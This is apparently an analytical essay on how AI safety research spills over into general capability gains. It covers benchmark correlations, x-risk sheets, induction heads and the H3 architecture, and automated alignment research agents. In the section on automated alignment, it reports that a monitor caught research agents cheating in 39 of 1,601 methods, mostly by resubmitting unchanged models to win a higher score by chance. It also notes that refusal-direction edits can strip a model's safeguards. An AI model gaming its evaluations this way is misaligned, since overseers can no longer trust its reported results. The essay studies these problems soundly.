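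A low correlation with general capability does not make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues say. A benchmark that gave out random scores would have a correlation near zero. R-Judge's specificity has a low correlation, yet a model that labels every record safe gets a perfect score on it. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the *Safetywashing* data to compare benchmarks that have low correlations with capability, and reports that many of them are nearly unrelated to one another, apart from the three kinds of jailbreak. Their low correlations with capability are not enough to show that they all measure safety.

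A high correlation can have more than one cause. Greater capability might improve the safety score, or the companies that can afford the largest models might also do the most safety training. In the second case, building a bigger model without the extra training would not automatically improve safety. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on which organisation built them, so developers' choices probably matter as well as scale.

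### A correlation threshold for grants

Ren and colleagues observe that researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes using their correlation between safety benchmarks and general capability as a filter. Under this proposal, an independent body arranges deals in which competing AI companies share computing power, data and research. It charges them a Pigouvian tax, a fee equal to the expected harm from the resulting faster progress, and spends the money on alignment research.

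Some of that research might speed up capabilities, and Kapelko's model represents this with a number ρ between 0 and 1. If the fund spends money at a rate F, then

growth in the rate of safety learning = α(1 − ρ)F

speed of capability progress = μ₀ + κρF

Here α is how much safety learning the money buys, κ is how strongly leaked money accelerates capability, and μ₀ is the speed of capability progress without the fund. The fund has to make deployment safe enough before the leading company reaches the point where competition pushes it to deploy. In a simplified version of the model, it succeeds if

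F × [τΓα(1 − ρ) − Lκρ] > Lμ₀

where τ is the time spent on safety research before deployment, Γ is how far the leading company still has to go, and L is how much safety learning is still needed. The right-hand side is positive, so the fund can succeed only if the bracket is positive too, which requires

ρ < τΓα / (τΓα + Lκ)

Suppose that τΓα is 3 and Lκ is 2, so the threshold is 0.6. At ρ = 0.3 the bracket is 3 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.5, and a large enough fund will succeed. At ρ = 0.7 it is −0.5, and no amount of money is enough. In a stricter version, where safety learning accumulates over time, Kapelko finds that even a small leak eventually makes the fund fail if spending grows without limit. The proposed rule is therefore to finance only projects whose measured correlation is at or below a cap set some way below the threshold.

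The algebra is sound if ρ is the share of the money that ends up advancing capability. But Kapelko treats ρ as the correlation from *Safetywashing*, which is a different quantity. A correlation of 80% means that two rankings of models are similar, not that 80 cents of each dollar go to capability. It would be the same whether the research accelerated capability by a day or by a year. Unlike a share, a correlation can also be negative. Putting sycophancy's −66.8% into the equations implies that 167% of the money goes to safety and that the fund slows capability progress.

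It is also unclear how anyone would measure a project's correlation with general capability. The method in *Safetywashing* needs safety scores from many models, which a grant application does not have. The fund could use the correlation of the benchmark the project aims to improve, but then every project with the same benchmark would get the same number. A team that rescales one model's confidence and a team that trains a larger model would both get 95.5% if they reported Brier scores, and the fund would reject both. Projects on transparency, anomaly detection or trojans would have no number, because Ren and colleagues left out those areas for lack of well-established benchmarks. Kapelko nevertheless cites *Safetywashing* for the average capability spillover per dollar of interpretability research, a figure the paper does not contain.

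Even a project with a suitable benchmark could pass or fail for arbitrary reasons. If the correlation were capped at 40%, a project aimed at R-Judge's specificity would fail when the correlation was calculated across the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, but pass when it was calculated across twenty. An applicant who could choose between F1 and specificity would pick specificity.

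Kapelko admits that some capability leakage from interpretability may be unavoidable and argues that the filter would at worst reproduce how funders allocate money now. That would be true if the filter were merely uninformative, but it could do worse than funders who read the proposals, by rejecting the harmless work on confidence and approving the automated researchers. Measuring each method's own effect on capability, as in the two-step procedure of Hendrycks and Mazeika, would come closer to what the equations require. The result would still have to be converted into how much a dollar of research speeds up the field, which neither Kapelko nor Ren and colleagues have estimated.

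## The x-risk sheet and other written impact statements

Authors can write down the side effects they expect their research to have even when there are no benchmark scores to correlate, as in a grant application, or no model to test, as in a mathematical proof. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a form for this, the x-risk sheet, and published it as an appendix to their 2022 paper. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) Researchers fill in the sheet for their own paper and attach it as an appendix. Seven of its 15 items call for a written answer, and the other eight are boxes to tick.

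### The fifteen items

The first eight items ask about the work's long-term effect. Authors explain how it could reduce existential risk, which hazards it would reduce directly, and which "diffuse" factors it would improve, such as safety culture or the cost of adding safety features. They also describe a future in which the research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. Hendrycks and Mazeika included diffuse factors because they think accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes. Researchers who had to show how their work would directly prevent a disaster would leave out important indirect effects.

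Authors then tick any of four boxes that count against the work. The first is for fragile findings, such as those that rest on strong theoretical assumptions. The second is for tasks at which no practical system could plausibly do much better than people. The third is for approaches that depend on expert supervision or human reliability. The fourth is for methods that trade off strongly against general capabilities or economic value. Developers under competitive pressure are unlikely to adopt such methods unless regulations force them to.

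The next six items are about the balance between safety and general capabilities.

| Item | What authors write or tick |
|---|---|
| Overview | Write how the work improves safety more than general capabilities |
| Red teaming | Write one way in which the work hastens general capabilities or the onset of existential risks |
| General tasks | Tick if the work advances tasks that capability researchers usually study |
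| General goals | Tick if the work improves, or facilitates research towards, any of 19 listed goals or similar ones; the list includes prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning and helpfulness |
| Correlation with general aptitude | Tick if general cognitive ability or educational attainment is known to predict the skill strongly |
| Safety via capabilities | Tick if the work advances safety along with, or as a result of, other capabilities or the study of AI |

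The last item is a space for clarifications and uncertainties.

The sheet doesn't require either of the two measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend in the body of their paper. For the overview, authors can give "a sketch, overview, or case", and a simple way to make the case is to argue that the work improves safety and has no appreciable capability externality. The sheet has no total score, and according to a note at the top, no single answer decides whether the work helps reduce existential risk.

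Some of the boxes are hard to apply. The one on general aptitude is about skills that clever people tend to be good at, but such skills do not necessarily improve as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues later measured correlations among models directly, which is closer to what an assessor wants to know. The list of general goals is broad enough to include helpfulness and following clear instructions, so an author who took the wording literally would tick the box for almost any method that trains a model on human feedback.

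### Two completed sheets

Hendrycks and Mazeika completed example sheets for five published papers. One is for *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which introduced the technique most researchers now mean by "adversarial training". During training, an algorithm searches for small changes to the input that most mislead the network, and the network learns from the altered inputs.

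The case for its relevance to existential risk is an analogy. A powerful AI system with a flawed objective would look for ways to exploit the flaws, much as an adversary looks for weaknesses in a classifier. Methods that withstand adversaries might therefore also help people build objectives that are harder to exploit. Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that the kind of small change used in the paper may be irrelevant to building such objectives.

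They write that the method lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and makes training considerably more expensive. They acknowledge that these drawbacks keep most real-world image classifiers from using adversarial training. They conclude that the method directly improves the balance between safety and capability, but they give no figures.

They answer the red-teaming question by saying that other research on adversarial training has improved the overall performance of language models. In the space for clarifications, they call the gain a one-off with limited potential and note that it was "not part of this work", which is why they leave the boxes for general tasks and general goals blank.

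Another sheet is for *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, which Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote. The paper introduced 25 text adventure games in which people had labelled the morality of the actions, so that researchers could measure whether an agent behaves morally as it plays. The games overlap with an existing collection called Jericho, so according to the sheet they give capability researchers little that is new.

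But the team had also modified Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used software library, to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently in their experiments. The answer to the red-teaming question includes the admission that this contributes to general capabilities research. Efficiency is one of the listed general goals, so on a literal reading the box should be ticked. Hendrycks and Mazeika left it blank because the change was a minor part of the work and other tools already offered similar speedups.

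A third x-risk sheet covers outlier exposure, a method that trains anomaly detectors on varied examples of unusual data. It says that anomaly detection might one day improve active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples it learns from, but it also leaves the general-goals box blank because there had been little crossover so far.

Each of these judgments may be right, but together they show how much discretion the sheet gives researchers, who have an interest in a favourable answer. They can leave the box blank because someone else made the capability gain, because the gain was small and available elsewhere, or because it hasn't happened yet, and the form sets no threshold for any of these reasons. A tick isn't supposed to be decisive, so ticking the box would have done little harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika still gave reasons not to tick it, on sheets meant to show other researchers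 how to use the form.

The sheets also give more weight to indirect benefits than to indirect downsides. Part of the claimed benefit of adversarial training is that someone could eventually apply it to the objectives of advanced AI systems, but neither that application nor the gains for language models were part of the original work. The Jiminy Cricket games also get credit for helping future researchers improve alignment. An assessor who counts the benefits of what other people may do with a result should also count the downsides.

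### Sheets in other papers

At least seven other papers included a completed sheet between June 2022 and March 2024. This count may be incomplete, so the lack of a known example after March 2024 is only weak evidence that researchers have stopped using the form.

The most useful answers name a specific way the work could do harm. *SuperHF* (2023) presents a method of training on human feedback that is much easier to implement than RLHF. The paper reports no significant change in capability, but it also warns that RLHF's difficulty may have kept it largely to big AI laboratories. Making the process easier therefore carries its own risk, which no test of the paper's model could have revealed.

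*HarmBench* (2024) introduces a benchmark for automated red teaming, in which software searches for inputs that make a model misbehave. The paper warns that such tools could make AI systems more reliable, which would strengthen the economic incentive to deploy them with more autonomy. Developers could also use the tools to find failures on ordinary tasks. The paper says the contribution to preventing misuse currently outweighs these effects, but it doesn't estimate the size of either. Much of its concern is about commercial value, which Hendrycks does not count as a general capability.

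Other answers give a reader little to check. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) answers the overview question by saying that the authors intentionally removed all AI capabilities ideas from the paper. This may have been responsible, but a reader can't tell what they removed or whether the remaining ideas have side effects. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), a conceptual paper, answers that anyone trying to improve general capabilities should first consider safety in its social context. This is advice to other people and doesn't compare the paper's own effects.

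*Representation Engineering* (2023) has a better argument. It argues that its methods adjust the behaviour of a fixed model, so they don't broadly improve general capabilities. But adjusting a model's behaviour can still raise or lower its score on a reasoning test, so a benchmark result would be more convincing than the argument alone.

Authors can answer the red-teaming question without discussing capability, because its wording lets them name another way in which the work hastens existential risks. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the test of weapons-related knowledge, answered that the benchmark might serve as a roadmap for malicious use, and that its authors had tried to reduce this risk by dealing with sensitive information before publication. That danger is real, but it isn't a capability externality. The paper's only comment on general capabilities was that unlearning,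 which removes chosen knowledge from a trained model, does not improve them.

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) claims a very indirect benefit. Better forecasting would lead to better decisions, which would make conflict less likely and so reduce the pressure to turn AI into weapons. But prediction is the first item on the sheet's list of general goals. Hendrycks and Mazeika hope that safety research will one day produce superhuman forecasters of geopolitical events to help leaders make sound judgments, so one of the research directions they recommend aims at an ability that their own sheet treats as general.

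### Whether authors would exploit the form

A forecasting paper, probably this one, came up in an online exchange about whether people would exploit safety questionnaires. A critic had found the paper's explanation of its relevance to existential risk unconvincing. ThomasW, who worked for Hendrycks and co-wrote the Pragmatic AI Safety posts, replied. He agreed that people would exploit questionnaires but thought they could exploit blog posts, social influence and vague claims more easily.

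Without a sheet, he argued, the forecasting researchers could still have told funders that their work was relevant to safety, and the critic would have had no written claim to dispute. Authors can't adjust a published answer to suit each audience. A standard form also stops them from choosing which points to raise. If a paper is mostly about capabilities, its authors have to admit it or make a contorted argument that others can refute.

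This is a good argument for having something in writing, but it only works if someone reads the answers and objects to the bad ones. ThomasW accepted that no sheet could help if funders just looked at the boxes and approved the work. In the example sheets, someone who read only the general-goals boxes would miss the faster sampling library and the gains for language models, which appear in the written answers. The argument also fails for answers nobody can refute, such as a statement that the authors removed some ideas before publication.

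ThomasW suggested requiring the sheet for all papers that seek AI safety funding, or for all that claim to be about AI safety. He was more worried about including it at every conference. This was his personal suggestion, not a funder's policy.

A 2022 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, offered researchers money to write about existential risk. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* announced $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. The ML Safety Newsletter advertised awards for "AI Risk Analyses". Entrants had to engage with existing arguments about existential risks or strategies to reduce them, but the announcement did not require an x-risk sheet. A prize like this rewards researchers for explaining well why their work matters, but not necessarily for being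 candid about its side effects.

### Broader impact statements at large conferences

NeurIPS had already tried written impact statements on a much larger scale. In 2020 it required authors to describe their work's broader impact, including its ethical aspects and possible social consequences. The following year it replaced the statement with a checklist that included a question about negative social impacts.

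Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) analysed the 2020 statements. According to *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), the analysis found that most authors engaged with the task superficially and emphasised the positive effects of their work over the negative ones. *Position* also cites interviews by Do and colleagues (2023) with researchers in several areas of computer science, who acknowledged that they needed to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so, partly because academic culture prioritises rapid progress.

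These findings are a reason to expect little from a compulsory x-risk sheet, although the sheet differs from the NeurIPS requirement. NeurIPS asked a broad question of everyone, including researchers with no interest in the subject. The x-risk sheet's questions are narrower, and researchers have mostly used it without any known requirement. Its red-teaming question also makes it harder to write only about benefits. But the interviews suggest that a better form would not be enough, because researchers would still have little incentive to spend time on it.

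Many leading conferences now require an impact or ethics statement. At ICML, a major machine learning conference, authors can often meet the requirement with a stock sentence. The 2026 guidelines, like earlier ones, allow this when a paper's expected social implications are "well established when advancing the field of Machine Learning". They also encourage authors to consider particular risks, but Ball and Hackemann object that the stock sentence makes superficial engagement easier.

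The exemption is especially unhelpful for capability externalities, because more capable AI systems are probably the best-established consequence of advancing machine learning. If a safety paper's main side effect is to speed up general progress, its authors could reasonably conclude that the stock sentence covers it.

### Dual-use assessments for alignment papers

Ball and Hackemann are concerned with a different side effect, the use of alignment methods for censorship and manipulation. The same methods that train a model to withhold bomb-making instructions can train it to withhold historical facts or political opinions. They cite a report that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse to answer. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann want researchers to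 discuss such uses sincerely in their papers, but they don't want alignment research to stop.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) makes the more specific proposal that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of dual-use risk as standard. (Dual-use technologies have both good and harmful uses.) Authors would state whether their technique makes it more likely that irresponsible or malicious people will misuse AI systems in dangerous ways.

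Their argument is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans at almost all cognitive work. If such a system pursued goals nobody intended, it might try to take control from humanity, but its owners also couldn't reliably use it for their own plans. Alignment techniques make a system's behaviour more predictable and useful, so they could reduce the risk of an AI takeover while making catastrophic misuse easier.

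This could happen in several ways. A user might get past the safeguards of a system that otherwise follows instructions well. Designers might use alignment techniques to give a system harmful goals, for their own purposes or because a government has coerced them. Someone might steal a well-behaved system and retrain it with the same techniques. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think research on robustness carries less of this risk, because it aims to keep a system's behaviour stable rather than to change it.

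They call the matter necessarily speculative and examine only a few techniques. They also don't think an increase in misuse risk is enough reason to give up on alignment, since alignment may reduce takeover risk by more. A dual-use assessment would therefore be one input to a decision about a technique, just as a measured capability gain is under the balance rule.

Misuse of an alignment technique is a different problem from a gain in general capability, because a technique can give a model's owner more control without changing any of the model's capability scores. Suppose a new method makes a model refuse forbidden topics 99% of the time instead of 80%, with no effect on its reasoning or knowledge. The method would pass the avoidance rule, but it would be as useful for blocking criticism of the government as for blocking instructions for making weapons.

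The two problems also call for different remedies. Researchers can sometimes avoid a capability gain by choosing a narrower goal, such as calibration. Misuse risk is harder to remove from a technique whose purpose is control, because the better the technique works, the more useful it is to a malicious owner. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest looking for safety methods that reduce takeover risk without giving anyone fine-grained control over an AI system's behaviour.

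A paper could therefore need two statements, one about general capability and one about misuse. The x-risk sheet combines them in its red-teaming question, which allowed the WMDP team to answer only about misuse. Separate questions would fix this, but the answer about misuse would be harder to check than the one about capability. Authors can support a claim about general capability with benchmark scores. Misuse depends on who has access to a technique, what they want and who is monitoring them, and a researcher who has invented a training method may know little about these.

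## How interpretability and other safety findings feed capability research

A safety result can make AI systems more capable in several ways. Most simply, researchers may change a network to make it easier to understand and find that it also performs better, though such changes have more often reduced performance somewhat or left it unchanged. A finding can also motivate someone else's design, and shared code can save other teams work, as the faster text generation from the Jiminy Cricket project might have done. Developers can also use tools built by safety researchers to test and fix their models faster.

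If a team spends ten days on each experiment, including two working out what went wrong, an interpretability tool that halves the diagnosis time cuts the cycle to nine days and lets the team run about 11% more experiments a year. This speedup would not appear in any benchmark score, and the team might never publish anything that mentions the tool. A finding that motivates a new design is easier to trace, because the designers usually cite it. One well-documented example is H3, a language-model architecture from December 2022 that drew on an interpretability study from March of that year.

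### Induction heads

Most language models are transformers, networks whose central operation is attention. When a transformer processes a token (a word or part of a word), attention brings in information from earlier tokens. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which selects earlier tokens in its own way.

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A comes up again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the probability of "sat".

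This takes two heads in different layers. The first adds information about the previous token to each token's representation, so the representation of "sat" includes that "cat" came just before it. When "cat" appears again, the second head, the induction head, uses that information to pick out "sat" and raise its probability. The rule works for any A and B, even in a random sequence, so it isn't a memorised table of common word pairs.

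Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most of the in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning is a model's ability to predict better as it gets further into a text, without extra training. They measured it by comparing the model's prediction error on the 500th token with its error on the 50th.

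Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads formed at the same early stage at which most of the in-context learning appeared. When they altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the jump in in-context learning moved too. In small models, switching off the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models was mainly correlational, and they warned that something else might explain the correlation.

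They did the study for safety reasons, hoping that reverse-engineering models would help researchers fix safety problems and anticipate new ones. They also thought a sudden jump in ability was worth studying because dangerous behaviour might emerge just as suddenly. They didn't produce a more capable model, so there was no gain for a before-and-after comparison to measure. But the mechanism they described underlies a general ability, and anyone who wanted to give that ability to another kind of network now had an account of how it might work and a simple way to test for it.

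### How H3 used the finding

Attention is expensive for long texts. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by carrying forward a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updating it at each token:

xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ

yᵢ = Cxᵢ + Duᵢ

Here u is the input, x is the state, y is the output, and A, B, C and D are matrices. The computation for each new token doesn't grow with the length of the text. But in 2022, state space models were clearly worse than transformers at language.

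To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, gave small models two artificial tasks. In the induction head task, a special marker appears once in a sequence and again at the end, and the model has to produce the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads letter-number pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", then one of the letters, and has to give the matching number. Fu and colleagues justified these tasks by citing Olsson and colleagues' argument that the ability to solve such tasks accounts for most in-context learning.

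| Two-layer model | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (a state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that existing state space models could not remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens across a sequence. They designed H3 to do both. Each H3 layer contains two state space models. The first holds the most recent tokens in order, shifting them along by one place at every step. The second can hold information for the rest of the text. The layer also compares tokens by multiplying the models' outputs by signals from other tokens.

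In associative recall, the first part lets the layer check whether the previous token was "a". If it was, the second part stores the current token, "2", and the layer outputs it when "a" comes up again. This resembles the pair of heads in a transformer, where one head supplies information about the previous token and the other uses it to find a match. Fu and colleagues took the multiplication step from linear attention, an earlier variant of attention that needs less compute.

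### How much the safety finding contributed

Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text and measured their perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. They also tried hybrids in which two of the twelve layers used attention.

| Model | Perplexity | Perplexity of hybrid with two attention layers |
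|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 20.6 | |

H3 without attention came within 0.4 points of the transformer, while Gated State Spaces was 3.4 points behind. The H3 hybrid beat the transformer by one point. Fu and colleagues then scaled the hybrid to 2.7 billion parameters. With no worked examples in the prompt, it averaged 56.8% on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 55.5% for the better of two transformers of that size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer.

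The induction-heads study contributed somewhat to the 3-point gap between H3 and Gated State Spaces, since Fu and colleagues designed H3 around the two tasks. It contributed much less to the H3 hybrid's win over the transformer. Gated State Spaces did barely better than chance on the induction head task, yet with two attention layers it also beat the transformer and came within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid, probably because the attention layers supplied the recall it lacked. The faster generation had nothing to do with induction heads, because any state space model can produce the next token from its current state without reprocessing the whole text.

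Even the 3-point gap isn't wholly due to interpretability. Fu and colleagues credit the associative recall task to a 2016 paper by Ba and colleagues, which predates the transformer. Existing state space models scored 78% and 86% on that task, against 100% for attention, so someone could have spotted the weakness without knowing about induction heads. The 2022 study contributed a test that showed the weakness much more clearly, and a reason to think that such a simple test was relevant to real language. It may have brought H3 forward by some months, though nobody can measure this.

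Fu and colleagues could build a layer around the induction-heads hypothesis, train the layer and see whether perplexity fell, without proof that the hypothesis held for large models. If it had been wrong, they would have lost some time and computing power. A safety team needs much stronger evidence before using the same finding, because if it relied on a mistaken account of a model's inner workings, it might release a dangerous system.

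### What became of these models

The Hyena architecture built on H3. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about the two papers, quotes Hyena's acknowledgements, which say the work "would not have been possible without" several influences, including Olsson and colleagues' study. Researchers tend to be generous in acknowledgements, so this is better evidence that the study had some influence than that Hyena depended on it. The post concluded that neither paper would bring powerful AI much closer and that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art.

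Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, later wrote *Mamba* (2023) with Albert Gu. Mamba became the best-known state space model for language. But a state of fixed size can hold only so much of a long text, which limits exact recall. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) cites a paper from the same year titled *Repeat after me: Transformers are better than state space models at copying*. Induction heads copy text, so H3 had not permanently fixed the weakness it was meant to fix.

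Some developers have since combined the two approaches. Jamba, which AI21 Labs released in 2024, mixes Mamba layers with attention layers, much as the H3 hybrid mixed H3 layers with attention layers. This line of research has therefore had some lasting influence, but it's harder to say whether it has affected the most capable models, because several leading companies keep their architectures secret.

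In the 2023 forum exchange, the defender of Hendrycks's position could not name a state-of-the-art model that was more accurate because of interpretability. H3 was too small to be a counterexample, since its largest version had 2.7 billion parameters and GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020. Potts (2025) gives a much older counterexample in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to trace a vision network's responses back to parts of the image, and used it to find a state-of-the-art ImageNet classifier. Their work came long before most of the safety-motivated research that the two sides were arguing about.

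Potts says the list of such cases could be very long. He includes H3, a later model called BASED, and register tokens, which improved vision transformers. He also counts looser analysis, such as the studies that led to better ways of representing word order and helped make very long inputs possible. On that definition, interpretability has contributed to most major advances in AI, but the definition also covers almost any careful study of how networks behave. The case for a large externality from mechanistic interpretability is weaker, because it rests on the few examples in which someone identified a specific mechanism and a better model followed.

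### Interpretability as a training tool

More recently, interpretability has become part of some training methods. When Chen and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to make models resist jailbreaks, the agents combined ordinary safety training with edits to a "refusal direction". Arditi and colleagues (2024) had found that this pattern in a model's internal activity controls whether the model refuses a request.

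For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. According to Anthropic, the agents got cleaner examples with activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes. Across the ten failures, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's safety score and a perfect score. These results are for whole methods, so they don't show how much the interpretability techniques added.

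A developer could try the same procedure on a general ability. If steering made a model check its arithmetic more carefully, the developer could train the model on the improved answers. This might not be worth the trouble for arithmetic, because a program can already check the answers and developers can train on the correct ones directly. Steering would be more useful for abilities that are hard to grade automatically.

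Some interpretability researchers want their field to produce more practical results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls for work on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and for measuring progress by empirical feedback on proxy tasks. Potts goes further, recommending that the field produce more concrete improvements to models and rely less on AI safety as a justification. If the field took his advice, some of its capability gains would be deliberate rather than side effects.

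### Whether the two kinds of usefulness grow together

A common worry is that interpretability has had few capability externalities only because it isn't yet good enough to be much use. People who understand a system can change it for whatever purpose they like. If researchers understood models well enough to detect deception reliably, they might also know enough to make models far more efficient. In that case, the field's limited effect on capabilities so far would be a poor guide to its future effect.

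The record so far doesn't fit neatly with the idea that interpretability becomes useful for safety and capability at the same pace. Potts could list several ways in which interpretability had improved models, but in August 2025 he still had no success story for safety. He gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. As far as the public knows, interpretability played no part. Safety may lag partly because the standards of evidence differ, since a designer can try out a rough idea that would be too uncertain for a safety case.

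There are also reasons to expect safety research to catch up. Capability researchers already have many ways to improve a model, so one more may add little, while safety researchers have few ways to tell whether a model is hiding its goals, so a method that worked would be very valuable to them. But trial and error becomes more expensive as training runs grow, which gives capability researchers more reason to look for insights elsewhere.

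How much a safety finding helps capability research probably depends on what the study is about. Olsson and colleagues investigated how models learn from context, which is useful to anyone designing a new architecture. The refusal direction is mostly useful to people who want a model to refuse more or less often, including those who want to remove its safeguards. Removing safeguards is a misuse risk rather than a gain in general ability. The worry is much more convincing for research into how networks learn and represent things in general than for research into a particular unwanted behaviour. These are only a few cases, though, and their capability and safety gains are both small compared with what the worry is about.

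### Automated alignment research

Agents that do alignment research could have a larger externality, because their process may be just as useful for capability research. In Chen and colleagues' system, four agents first survey the literature. Five more then work in parallel on the same alignment failure for up to 48 hours. Each proposes a method and describes it in a short paper. A monitor checks the code, the agent trains a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scores the result. The agents can read each other's results on a shared forum before they try again.

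Very little of this is specific to safety. A developer could turn the agents to capability research by making the tests of general ability the target instead of a safeguard. Anthropic has released the code for others to use in aligning their own models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) also releases an agent that reduces safety failures with little human help. It is an open question whether such agents would do as well on capability. Developers have already put enormous effort into raising mathematics scores, so there may be fewer easy improvements left.

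Chen and colleagues also compared ways of organising research agents. The agents working on sycophancy closed 23.3% of the safety gap with the forum and 17.1% without it. Removing the literature survey reduced the result from 29.4% to 20.7%, while removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be due to chance. If they are real, they would probably apply to agents doing capability research too.

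Even the safeguards could help capability research. Through monitoring, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly cases where an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. A company that used agents for capability research would have the same problem and want the same monitor.

All this may matter less than it seems, because capability research was being automated anyway.

 

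Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) observes that AI models already help develop their successors, and asks whether they can also help with alignment research. Chen and colleagues' agents run on Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model that was already good at research tasks. A company with its own research agents would gain little from the published code except a few ideas about organisation.

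Some safety problems are close to problems in capability research. Anthropic has described agents that outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Safety researchers study this problem to prepare for a time when people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. But a good solution would also help developers train models on tasks for which nobody can supply reliable answers, and that could raise general ability.

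Automation can also speed up capability research by freeing resources. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The test covered only ten kinds of failure, and Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive further training. If the approach proved reliable, developers could spend less time and computing power on alignment. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers who save time through automation might use it to advance capabilities.

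Chan and colleagues also think safety research may be harder to accelerate than capability research, because safety is harder to measure, especially if a model tries to hide its misbehaviour. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that many alignment tasks are hard to supervise, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The same agents might therefore produce real capability gains but safety results that only look convincing. Chen and colleagues avoided much of the measurement problem by choosing failures for which benchmarks already existed.

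There is little data on whether automation benefits safety or capability research more. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies compare how well AI systems perform on safety and capability research tasks, and ask staff on safety and pretraining teams how much AI has raised their productivity. These comparisons would show whether automation favours one kind of research, but not how much safety work helps capability research. If a pretraining team became more productive by adopting an agent that the safety team had built, the survey would record the gain without showing that it came from safety work. To measure this side effect, the company would also have to track where its tools came from.

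## Gains at the frontier and gains that help others catch up

H3 improved on earlier state space models but not on the leading developers' transformers, so whether it advanced AI capabilities depends on the baseline. The same is true of any capability gain from safety research.

The absolute gain from a new method is the difference in capability between a model that uses it and the same model without it, which is what a before-and-after benchmark comparison measures. A frontier gain lets the most advanced developers do what none of them could do before, while a catch-up gain only brings other developers closer to what the most advanced already have. The counterfactual gain is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the research, so it shrinks if someone else was about to find the same method. Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the counterfactual gain when they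 discounted the faster text generation in the Jiminy Cricket project because other tools offered similar speedups.

### One training trick against three baselines

Suppose a safety team publishes a training trick that lets developers reach the same capability with 20% less compute. The most advanced laboratory already uses the trick privately, and everyone else would have found it in six months.

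A developer who used to need 100 units of compute now needs 80, so each unit does the work of 100/80 = 1.25 units before. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calls this factor the compute efficiency gain. Multiplying it by a developer's actual compute gives its "effective compute".

| Baseline | Most advanced laboratory | Other developers |
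|---|---|---|
| The same model without the trick | 25% more effective compute | 25% more effective compute |
| What the most advanced laboratory already has | Nothing new | Nothing new, only catching up |
| What would have happened anyway | No change | 25% more for six months, then no change |

Getting the trick six months early would put the other developers about five weeks ahead of their old schedule for those six months, after which they would be back on it. Epoch AI's best guess is that better software cuts the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold each year, so a 1.25-fold improvement normally takes log 1.25 / log 10 = 0.097 years, or about five weeks. Epoch AI is very unsure of the yearly rate, and its 80% range of 2 to 50 times gives a head start of three weeks to four months. Growing compute budgets would shorten it further.

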